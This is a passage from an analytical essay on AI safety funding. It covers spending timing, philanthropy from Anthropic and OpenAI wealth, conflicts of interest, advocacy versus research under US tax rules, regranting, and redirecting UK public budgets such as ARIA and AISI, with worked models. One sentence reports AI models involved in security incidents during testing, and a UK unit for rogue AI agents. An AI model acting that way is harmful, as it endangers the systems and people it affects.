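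All these numbers are fragile. A reviewer who had modelled the problem differently found that the part of Cook and Corlouer's model covering spending after a "fire alarm", an event that makes the danger obvious, gave different answers depending on the unit of money. The reply was that the error doesn't affect the main results, which assume no such spending, but the reviewer thought that other mistakes also made the numbers unreliable. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it strange that spending peaks after the most likely arrival date of advanced AI, and asked whether this counted against the whole model.

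The best time to spend also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that setting the direction of a young field is most valuable early, because the effects last for many years, while work that depends on knowing which problems matter is most valuable late, when people are close enough to the danger to see them clearly. One alignment researcher thinks that most of the safety community's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. If so, funders should save money for later research. But that research will need experienced people, so idle money may do the most good now if it pays for training and new organisations.

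Some donors have concluded that they should give quickly. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, writes in an essay recorded by EA Forum Podcast (2026) that transformative AI is coming very fast and that this is "a key window of opportunity". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes a reason he gave earlier, that if a large amount of money is about to reach the charities he supports, his own dollars are worth more before it arrives.

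### Gifts from people made rich by AI companies

Much of that money would come from Anthropic, which has now gone public. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of what employees have pledged and what the company will add. The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion.

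| Source | Estimated value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112B | Charities they choose |
| Pledges by Anthropic employees | $23B | Charities they choose |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53B | The same charities |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80B | Making AI more beneficial to humanity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130B (March 2026) | Health, AI resilience and other causes |

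These figures should not be added together. They use different share prices, and the employee pledges may include some of the founders' shares.

Most of the money may never go to AI safety. The first commitment from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 but gave no date for spending it. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports a firmer plan to give $1 billion over the following year, much of it for health research and the effects of AI on jobs. That is less than 1% of the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI (calculated), but far more than the $7.6 million it gave in 2024. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reports that the foundation announced its first AI resilience grants in June, worth more than $130 million. They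 cover biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 community groups, arts organisations and local media that received another $50 million in October.

If Anthropic's co-founders gave away 5% of their pledged wealth each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.1 billion a year, about 60% of its 2026 funding pool (calculated). If returns to funding are logarithmic, this would reduce the value of the next dollar by more than a third.

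But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the value may change a lot before then. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, a third of the present figure. The pledges also aren't legally binding, and very rich people often give little in the early years. Organisations that rely on the money too soon could lose it, as charities lost grants promised by FTX's foundation when the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, still expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

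An adviser who works with Anthropic's employees could raise money, move it or put idle money to use. If she persuades an engineer to support AI safety instead of malaria nets, the field gains new money, but v_o is high. If he already planned to support AI safety, her advice only moves money within the field. If he would have left his shares in a donor-advised fund (an account for money committed to charity but not yet granted), she can speed up the grants. Anthropic matches donations from longer-serving employees 3 to 1 and those from newer employees 1 to 1. Advice on $1 million of an early employee's shares can therefore affect $4 million, if the match goes where the employee chooses.

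Some AI safety organisations can't easily take this money. METR told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it usually applies tighter rules than this. Epoch AI does accept money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

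Donations from AI company employees create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Critics expect donors from the industry to avoid groups that want to slow it down, such as PauseAI. Even donors who aren't trying to protect the industry may favour people who share their view of AI risk.

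Existing funders could solve part of the problem by moving their own money. Suppose Anthropic employees take over Coefficient Giving's grants to a training programme that produces 3 units of value per dollar. Coefficient Giving then gives the freed money to an independent evaluator that produces 4 units per dollar and refuses money from the industry. Each dollar from the employees therefore adds 4 units. This works only if existing funders are willing to support organisations that the new donors can't or won't fund, including those that criticise AI companies.

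### Should donors switch from research to advocacy?

*stop donating to ai safety research* (2026) argues that individual donors should fund political advocacy instead of research, because without laws companies can ignore any safety technique that slows them down. Research groups receive tens of millions of dollars from large funders, while the largest AI safety advocacy organisation in the United States spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying that year.

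American tax law helps explain the difference. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. Advocacy organisations known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them, and private foundations can give them very little. Anthropic's new fund cannot pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

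A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity can't deduct the first $25,000 of the gift (0.5% of her income). Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves her $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to an advocacy organisation, which isn't deductible. Switching to advocacy therefore does more good only if it is worth more than about 1.52 times as much per dollar as research (calculated). A small donor whose gifts all fall below the 0.5% threshold gets no deduction either way, so switching does more good if advocacy is worth even slightly more per dollar.

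Anthropic's matching gifts raise the threshold for choosing advocacy over research. The author notes that most corporate matching programmes don't cover advocacy organisations. If Anthropic's doesn't either, an employee with a 3-to-1 match can turn $1 million for research into $4 million, and advocacy has to be about six times as good per dollar (a calculation that ignores state and capital gains taxes). The people with the most money to give may therefore have the strongest financial reason to keep funding research.

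Political donations might exceed even that threshold. In the comments on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, wrote in October 2025 that some gifts to politicians and political action committees seemed five times as good as gifts to the best advocacy organisations. If those organisations are only slightly better than research charities, the political gifts could be more than six times as good as gifts to research charities. But he published no calculation. Only American citizens and permanent residents can make such gifts, and the gifts become public.

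A large gap in spending doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good, especially if industry responds by lobbying more. The lobbying figures also overstate the gap, since Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. A search for the word "policy" found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025, but a commenter named five more.

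Another commenter thought the important distinction is between research and advocacy, not between two kinds of tax status. Charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade also do advocacy, and they are short of money because most large funders dislike it. The same commenter found it hard to tell which lobbyists are effective because they do so much of their work in private.

Other writers agree that advocacy is neglected. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* calls it much more neglected than technical research. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames the difficulties of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, partly on the group's hiring mistakes and partly on funders who set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. All these writers want more money for advocacy, but none measures what it achieves.

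The argument is strongest where a rule prevents large funders from giving, because their money can't fill the gap later. It is weaker for advocacy charities that large funders could support but have chosen not to, because the funders may have had good reasons.

### Regranting and other quick ways to spend

Funders who are short of staff can delegate some of their grants through regranting, in which a donor gives individuals budgets to spend on projects they find. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, and the programme has cost $5.2 million so far. For 2026, Manifund hoped for between $2 million and $5 million, and asked donors to contribute 5% towards its costs.

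Its main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A part-time regrantor knows a few researchers well and can fund them before they apply anywhere. In 2023, for example, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million.

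Manifund also calculates that, because of the grant to Resolution, its own $143,000 for Timaeus is worth $7.6 million, a 53-fold gain and more than the whole programme has cost. This calculation treats grants like shares in a company, but a large later grant shows only that another funder thought highly of the work, not how much good the work did. Manifund is less impressed by its $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, because Apollo had already received $2 million from larger funders.

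Regranting is also hard to scale. At the 2025 average of about $154,000 per regrantor, it would take about 325 regrantors to give away the $50 million that one full-time grantmaker might move. With the budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 per person in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants, it would take about 110 people (both calculated). The fund's main rounds can place millions with known organisations after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators. Renewing a successful grant at a larger size is probably the quickest method, since the funder already knows the organisation, but it doesn't help projects that don't exist yet.

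How good quick grants have to be depends on how much the money would achieve if it were spent later. In the model above, if next year's options are as good as this year's, an unspent dollar is worth as much as 95 cents granted at the bar today, so after the 5% fee a regrantor's choices must be almost exactly as good as a professional's. If the pool grows by 60%, an unspent dollar is worth 59 cents, and a regrantor's choices need to be only 62% as good.

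Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and until recently they had good judgement but little money they could spend. Manifund now asks such people to pay for part of their own grant budgets. They bring new money and also choose the grants, so the large funders have no extra applications to review. But they still have a financial interest in the companies, so regranting is better suited to funding early research than to funding organisations that evaluate those companies.

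## Redirecting government research money

Governments spend far more on research than AI safety donors do, so a small change in a public budget can match a very large gift. The table shows some of the plans that Britain's science and technology department published for the bodies it funded (DSIT, 2025).

| Body | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Total for the four years from 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
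| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder | £8,811M | £9,220M | £9,986M | £38,586M |
| British contribution to EU research programmes | £2,736M | £2,121M | £2,200M | £8,716M |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research | £184M | £220M | £400M | £1,220M |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models | £66M | £60M | £60M | £240M |

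UKRI's budget for one year is more than six times the AI safety pool for 2026. Moving 0.1% of UKRI's budget to AISI would raise AISI's budget by 15% (calculated).

Most of this research does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe, so v_s is close to zero for someone who cares only about preventing one. But the money pays for things like cancer research and weather forecasting, and a fair comparison has to measure those benefits on the same scale as reductions in AI risk. The officials who would have to agree to a change will certainly consider them.

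Much of the money is also tied to a purpose. The Met Office's budget jumps to £456 million in 2027/28 because the government is contracted to pay for a supercomputer. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixes day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and capital budgets until 2029/30, and Parliament votes on the money each year. The EU fixes its research budget for seven years. Horizon Europe, the current programme, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, and the Commission has proposed €175 billion for its successor. The member states and the European Parliament still have to negotiate the new programme's budget and scope, according to DSIT, so the best time to argue for a larger safety share is before they finish.

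How hard it is to make a change depends on who has to agree to it. A programme director may be able to move money from one safety project to another. A department or a large research funder usually has to approve moving money from general research to safety, and the Treasury and Parliament have to approve new money.

### How ARIA moved £18 million

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly money can move inside a programme. It began in 2024 to use AI in places such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, £18 million was to go to a non-profit to develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025, with work to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

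Close to that deadline, programme director David Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that he hadn't thought of cancelling the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately. The chief executive agreed during a call.

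The £18 million went to another part of the same programme that builds open-source tools for AI agents to write software with machine-checked proofs that it behaves as intended. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the extra money would make the tools more ambitious and get them built sooner. By then ARIA had committed all the money for tools.

Dalrymple argued that paying for the machine learning would have added little if companies were going to develop it anyway. Suppose a pound spent on the tools does 1 unit of good and a pound spent on the cancelled work does 0.1. Moving £18 million to the tools then did as much good as giving them £16.2 million in new money that would otherwise have achieved nothing. Funding the tools could also add little, though, if AI models soon become good enough to build them without ARIA's help.

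Redirecting the rest of the programme took longer. In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, let existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity. It accepted proposals until 1 July and by October was funding eight projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, it is still looking for three to six teams for a £20 million cybersecurity call, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The programme ends in 2027, so a team that joins late will have little time.

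It is too early to say whether the new projects will do more good than the old ones would have. Ammann also attributes the change to international agreement on the programme's original safety approach having become less likely. A funder who mainly fears losing control of AI might value secure software less than that agreement, had it been achievable. Still, the case shows that a few people who already run a programme can redirect £18 million in a few conversations. ARIA gives its directors unusual freedom, and nothing in its account suggests that an outside campaign played any part.

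### The proposal to spend a third on safety

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for far more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*. They called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

No major government is known to have adopted the one-third target. In Britain, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 settlement included £2 billion for the government's AI plan, of which AISI received £240 million, or 12%. Reaching a third would have taken another £427 million (calculated). The comparison is rough because the plan also pays for non-research items such as computing capacity.

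AISI's money pays for a substantial amount of safety work. According to DSIT's annual report, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research into making AI systems behave as intended. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round attracted over 800 applications and led to 60 grants, averaging £450,000 each. The many rejections suggest that the project could have spent more, but they don't show how good the next 60 grants would have been.

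Moving money from general research to AISI has probably become harder since July 2026, because one department would now lose money to another. DSIT used to be responsible for both AISI and UKRI. In a reorganisation reported by Computer Weekly, AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI kept its £9.22 billion budget and moved to a new business and science department.

Donors can make such a shift easier by sharing the cost. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a $20 million programme on safe AI systems with Open Philanthropy as a partner. Suppose a donor funds a quarter of a similar programme and the agency takes the rest from ordinary research. If safety research is worth 1 per dollar and ordinary research is worth 0.1, each donated dollar adds 1 directly. It also moves three public dollars, which add 0.9 each, for a total of 3.7.

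### When only the label changes

A target such as one third also gives officials a reason to count more of their existing grants as safety research. "Safety and ethical use" could cover research on privacy, fairness or reliable medical software. If a funder reclassifies £10 million of grants in this way, the reported safety budget rises by £10 million while the same researchers carry on with the same projects.

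Renaming a government institute does not by itself show that its money is paying for different work. In February 2025, science secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later.

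Britain's Budget of October 2026 shows how much the share of AI money going to safety depends on what counts as safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts the AI package at more than £700 million, with over £415 million of it for AI security. But the security money includes £165 million for a biosecurity programme and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Only £120 million goes to AISI. Across this package and the £2 billion plan of 2025, the safety share is 24% if all the security money counts and 13% if only AISI's does (calculated).

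The biosecurity and cyber money may still do a lot of good, and techUK describes it as new, whereas the Budget's quantum money was repackaged. Readers can check whether a shift is real by asking which projects the funder stopped and which it now funds but would have rejected before. ARIA passes that test because it cancelled a competition and then paid for different work.

### New money and past budgets

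Officials usually start from last year's budget. In its request to Parliament for 2026/27, DSIT explains the main changes from the year before, such as an extra £117.2 million for the Government Digital Service. DSIT set AISI's budget at £60 million a year, which is what it would cost to maintain current operations. The budget was therefore due to stay flat until 2030, while the models AISI tests were likely to change enormously.

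Governments rarely make departments justify all their spending. HM Treasury called its 2025 review the first to do so in nearly 18 years. Large programmes also tend to keep budgets close to past levels. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion.

This makes public money hard to move, but a successful move has more lasting effects than a one-off grant. If officials shift £5 million a year to safety and keep it there for eight years, the campaign that persuaded them will have moved £40 million. Departments also have a reason to resist even a small transfer, because they know the money may never come back.

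A shock can override the usual pattern. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the new package four days before the Budget. If AISI spends its extra £120 million over the same four years as the original £240 million, its average budget rises from £60 million to £90 million a year (calculated). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

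The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing alarm. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. techUK had asked for more AISI funding and called the increase a win. If its request raised the chance of the £120 million by one percentage point, the request accounted for an expected £1.2 million. But with so much public alarm, the government might well have provided the money anyway.

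New public money has other uses too. The government could have spent the £120 million on hospitals, cut taxes or borrowed less, so v_o is above zero.

### Moving 1% of a British AI budget

The £2 billion AI plan gives an example of how much a campaign might redirect. Excluding AISI's £240 million leaves £1.76 billion, and 1% of that is £17.6 million over the whole settlement. The table compares a campaign to move this sum to safety research with a team that raises the same amount from donors. All the inputs below the first row are assumptions, and value is measured in pounds given at the funding bar.

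| | Moving public money | Raising money from donors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | £17.6M | £17.6M |
| Chance that the work brings it about | 10% | Included in the cost |
| Share that changes what researchers do | 50% | 100% |
| Value per pound in its new use | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Value per pound in its old use | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain | £0.44M | £8.8M |
| Cost | £0.5M | £1.76M |
| Gain per pound of cost | 0.9 | 5 |

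The new use of public money scores slightly lower because government rules limit what the money can fund. The fundraising cost is based on the assumption that every £1 spent raises £10, as in Founders Pledge's worked example.

A pound that really moves gains 0.5, the same as a pound from a donor, so the exchange rate R is 1. Fundraising does better in this example because the campaign will probably fail and, even if it succeeds, half the money would only be relabelled. With the other inputs unchanged, the campaign would need a 57% chance of success to match fundraising.

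The value of the old research hardly affects the result. If it were worthless, the campaign's gain per pound of cost would rise only from 0.9 to 1.1. Preventing all relabelling would double the gain, as would keeping the shift in place for a second period of the same length. A campaign with a 30% chance of success and no relabelling would reach 5.3, slightly better than fundraising. A campaign with the same 10% chance of success would also reach 5.3 if it aimed to move 6% of the budget, even if half of that money were relabelled.

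Nobody has good figures for the chance of success. Asking sometimes takes little time. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question in the House of Lords about what ministers were doing to strengthen AISI's resources. The question may have taken a few hours to arrange, but it probably did far less to change the budget than a well-run campaign would.

An official can spend much less than an outside campaign. Suppose she spends £10,000 worth of working time on the same proposal and has the same 10% chance of success. Her gain is 44 per pound spent, nearly nine times the fundraiser's. This is the strongest case for working on public budgets from inside government, though few officials can influence £17.6 million and many who try will have less than a 10% chance.

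### What the lost research was worth

The example values the old research at 0.1 per pound, which supporters of that research would dispute. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. At that rate, moving £17.6 million would lose the country £141 million in benefits if the safety research produced none.

At £2 million per life, roughly the value British transport planners use, the loss is equivalent to about 70 lives. To make up for it, the £17.6 million would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in Britain by about 1 in a million (calculated). In Jones's baseline, even $1 billion lowers the risk by far less, so the move would do harm unless early spending is much more effective or we count future generations.

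The £8 figure probably overstates the loss. It is an average, and officials asked to find 1% would try to cut the projects they expected to achieve least. Safety research can also produce ordinary benefits, such as more secure software. DSIT now plans to reallocate money when a programme underspends, for example because a call attracts few applicants, and to cut investments that aren't delivering. Moving unspent money displaces almost no research, so an official with a good safety project ready may face much less resistance than someone asking for a fixed share of the budget.

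## A worked comparison for a one-billion-dollar pool

Suppose funders have committed $1 billion to AI safety, and a donor can pay for one of two teams, each costing $5 million. Team A persuades funders to move money within the $1 billion pool, and Team B raises money from outside it. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Team A moves $100 million from options worth 1 unit of value per dollar to options that look five times as good. If half the variation in the estimates reflects real differences (ρ² = 0.5), the expected ratio shrinks from 5 to its square root, about 2.24. Other funders undo 30% of the shift by giving more to the options that lost money and less to those that gained it, so the net shift is only $70 million. Team A gains 70 million × (2.24 − 1), or about 87 million units of value.

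Team B raises $50 million. Donors would have given a fifth of this to AI safety anyway, so $40 million is new money. The new money goes to the same mix of options as the existing pool, which produces an average of 1.5 units of value per dollar. The donors would otherwise have done nothing useful with the $40 million, so Team B gains the full 60 million units.

Team A adds more units in total, but only because it handles twice as much money. Each dollar it moves adds about 0.87 units, compared with 1.2 for each dollar Team B raises. If both teams handled $50 million, Team B would add 60 million units and Team A would add 43 million.

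### The gap at which the teams tie

Let g be the number of times better the destination looks than the source, M the money moved, d the share of the move that other funders undo, N the new money, and q its value per dollar. The source is worth 1 per dollar, so the teams tie when

M(1 − d)(g^(ρ²) − 1) = N × q

Solving for g gives

g = (1 + Nq / (M(1 − d)))^(1/ρ²)

In the base case this is (1 + 60/70)², or about 3.4, so Team A does more good if the destination looks more than 3.4 times as good as the source. That corresponds to the destination actually being 1.86 times as good.

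The table changes one assumption at a time. Gains are in millions of units, for a destination that looks five times as good.

| Assumption | Team A's gain | Team B's gain | Apparent gap at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 87 | 60 | 3.4 |
| Other funders undo nothing | 124 | 60 | 2.6 |
| Estimates are less accurate (ρ² = 0.25) | 35 | 60 | 12 |
| New money goes to the better options | 87 | 89 | 5.4 |
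| Value at the destination falls by 20% as it fills | 55 | 60 | 5.4 |

If new money also goes to the better options, each new dollar is worth g^(ρ²) instead of 1.5. The teams then tie when the real gap is 70 / (70 − 40), or 2.33, and squaring this gives an apparent gap of 5.4. If the destinations fill up, so that the moved money does 20% less good there on average, the real gap at the start has to be 1.86 / 0.8, or 2.32, for the teams to tie. Under logarithmic returns, this 20% drop would happen if the destinations had about $130 million in total before receiving the $70 million.

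Even with a fivefold apparent gap, Team B does better in three of the five cases. Unfavourable changes compound. If ρ² is 0.25 and the destination also loses 20% of its value, Team A needs an apparent gap of 29.

### Which inputs matter most

The accuracy of the funder's estimates changes the answer more than anything else in the table. The real gap needed for a tie is 1.86 whether ρ² is 0.5 or 0.25, but a funder sees only estimates. When they are noisier, she needs to see a much larger gap before she can expect a real gap of that size.

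The amounts of money can matter just as much. If Team A moves only a third as much, or Team B raises three times as much, the tie rises from 3.4 to about 13. Flynn-Do warns that estimates for fundraising organisations can be off by that much.

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from reviews of research papers. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same tenth of its submissions. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), the correlation between the committees' quality scores was 0.546. If scores behave like logarithms of value and the committees made unrelated mistakes, ρ² is also about 0.55, which puts the tie at 3.1. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits the experiment, attributes about half the variance in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion.

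But two committees can agree and still misjudge which work will matter. The same reanalysis found no correlation between quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, and a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers. If grantmakers' accuracy were 0.22, ρ² would be about 0.05, an apparent fivefold gap would shrink to a factor of 1.08, and Team A would gain only 6 million units.

That is probably too pessimistic. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's value, and the scores also covered rigour. Looking at accepted and rejected papers separately also narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. Grantmakers can also interview applicants and check their past work. But they judge plans, which is harder than judging finished papers. For research grants, a ρ² of 0.25 is at least as plausible as 0.5.

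The evidence on fundraising is better. Team B brings in $8 of new money for each dollar it costs, and Giving What We Can (GWWC), which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, reports a similar return. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* estimates that it produced $16 million for such charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 per dollar. If Team B's return were also $7 per dollar, it would bring in $35 million and the tie would be at 3.1. But GWWC's figure is an average for past spending, and the next dollar spent on fundraising may bring in less. GWWC also raises money for effective charities in general, so AI safety fundraisers could do better or worse.

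Team B's assumption that 80% of its money would not have come otherwise looks optimistic next to that record. In *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work*, Giving What We Can expects an average new pledger to donate $100,000 over the course of the pledge, but credits itself with only about $15,000 after discounting for delay, less effective recipients and gifts that people would have made anyway. A low share of new money does not hurt Team B if it raises enough in total to compensate, because only the amount of new money counts.

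The forecast of about $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth is another reason to doubt that 80% of Team B's money is new. TNW, a technology news site, traces the forecast to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. A fundraiser who persuades one of these employees to give may only be collecting money the employee would have given anyway. If only 40% of Team B's money is new, its gain halves to 30 million units and the point at which the two teams tie falls to 2.0.

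Team B also looks worse if its donors would otherwise have put the money to good use. If that use would have done 0.5 units of good per dollar, Team B's net gain is 40 million units and the break-even point falls to 2.5.

There is much less evidence about Team A. Nobody has measured how much money a team of advisers can move for $5 million, how much of the change other funders undo, or how quickly AI safety organisations run out of good uses for money.

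### If the $100 million was idle

If nobody had yet granted the $100 million, Team A can find a use for it without taking funding from another option. Suppose other funders still cut their grants to the destinations by $30 million and spend that money on options worth 1 unit of good per dollar. The $100 million then produces 70 × 2.24 + 30 × 1, or about 187 million units of good.

How much credit Team A can claim for this depends on what would have happened to the money otherwise. The table uses the earlier assumptions that money saved for a year earns 5% and has a 10% chance of coming too late or being wasted.

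| What would otherwise have happened to the money | Team A's gain (millions of units) | Apparent gap at which the teams tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would ever have spent it usefully | 187 | None needed |
| Funders would have spent it a year later on options worth 1 | 92 | 3.2 |
| Funders would have spent it a year later on the same better options, with the same response from others | 10 | About 230 |

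So when the money is idle, Team A's work can be worth twice as much as in the base case or almost nothing. If the money would never have been spent usefully, Team A beats Team B even with options worth 1 per dollar. If competent funders would have made the same grants a year later, raising new money is clearly better.

Schmidt Sciences may be an example of a short delay. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety research between May and August 2026. It had planned to decide on two of them in the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from any of the three. Speeding up those decisions would help the applicants, but the same projects might well get the money anyway.

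Delays do more harm when organisations need the money to grow, which is why Coefficient Giving values money received today above money arriving in two years. It is short of staff, yet Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient Giving's careers page on 15 October. Someone who wants to put idle money to use may therefore have to do so through another funder.

### Real cases that resemble each scenario

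The base case resembles an attempt to move money away from an organisation with several funders, such as FAR.AI. If an adviser persuaded one funder to stop, the others could replace part of the money. Shared application systems make this easier. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and a project called grantmaking.ai. A project that one funder rejects can therefore reach others without applying again.

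The case without displacement is closest to redirecting Coefficient Giving's largest grants. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, and an adviser who wants to influence such grants may have little time. It took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

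Even without displacement, the gap has to be large enough to pay for the work. In global health, GiveWell's bar is about 1.33 times as high as Coefficient Giving's. If that gap is real, moving $100 million across it gains 33 million units, about half of what Team B achieves. Coefficient Giving can still benefit from closing such a small gap, because giving through GiveWell takes very little of its staff's time. A separate team that costs $5 million would do better to raise new money.

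The low-accuracy case is most likely when Team A compares different kinds of work. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examines reviews at the machine learning conference ICLR and warns against comparing scores between areas. A funder who moves money from interpretability to policy based on two teams' scores could make the same mistake, because the difference may show only that one team scores more generously.

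Experts sometimes disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked a panel of nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. An apparent fivefold gap in estimated value between two such grants is very weak evidence that one is better.

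New money is most likely to reach better options when donors give through a fund that selects carefully. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, has £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI, staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. If this process finds projects as good as those Team A would choose, Team A needs an apparent gap of more than 5.4 to do better than a fundraiser for the Alignment Project. If the reviewers choose no better than chance, new money does only average good and the break-even gap returns to 3.4.

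The value of money at its destination falls fastest when funders give more to organisations they already support. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, with more computing power and higher salaries. Its latest grant to Epoch AI covers three years and is more than double its support over the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If an organisation's budget triples and its returns are logarithmic, the average added dollar does 45% less good than the first. Team A would then need an apparent gap of about 11. The fall could be smaller if a larger team can take on projects that a smaller one could not.

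Starting new organisations avoids this problem but reduces accuracy, because new organisations have no record to judge. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations, with funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million. If a new organisation's first projects keep their full value but ρ² is only 0.25, the tie is at 12, about the same as for the established organisation that triples its budget.
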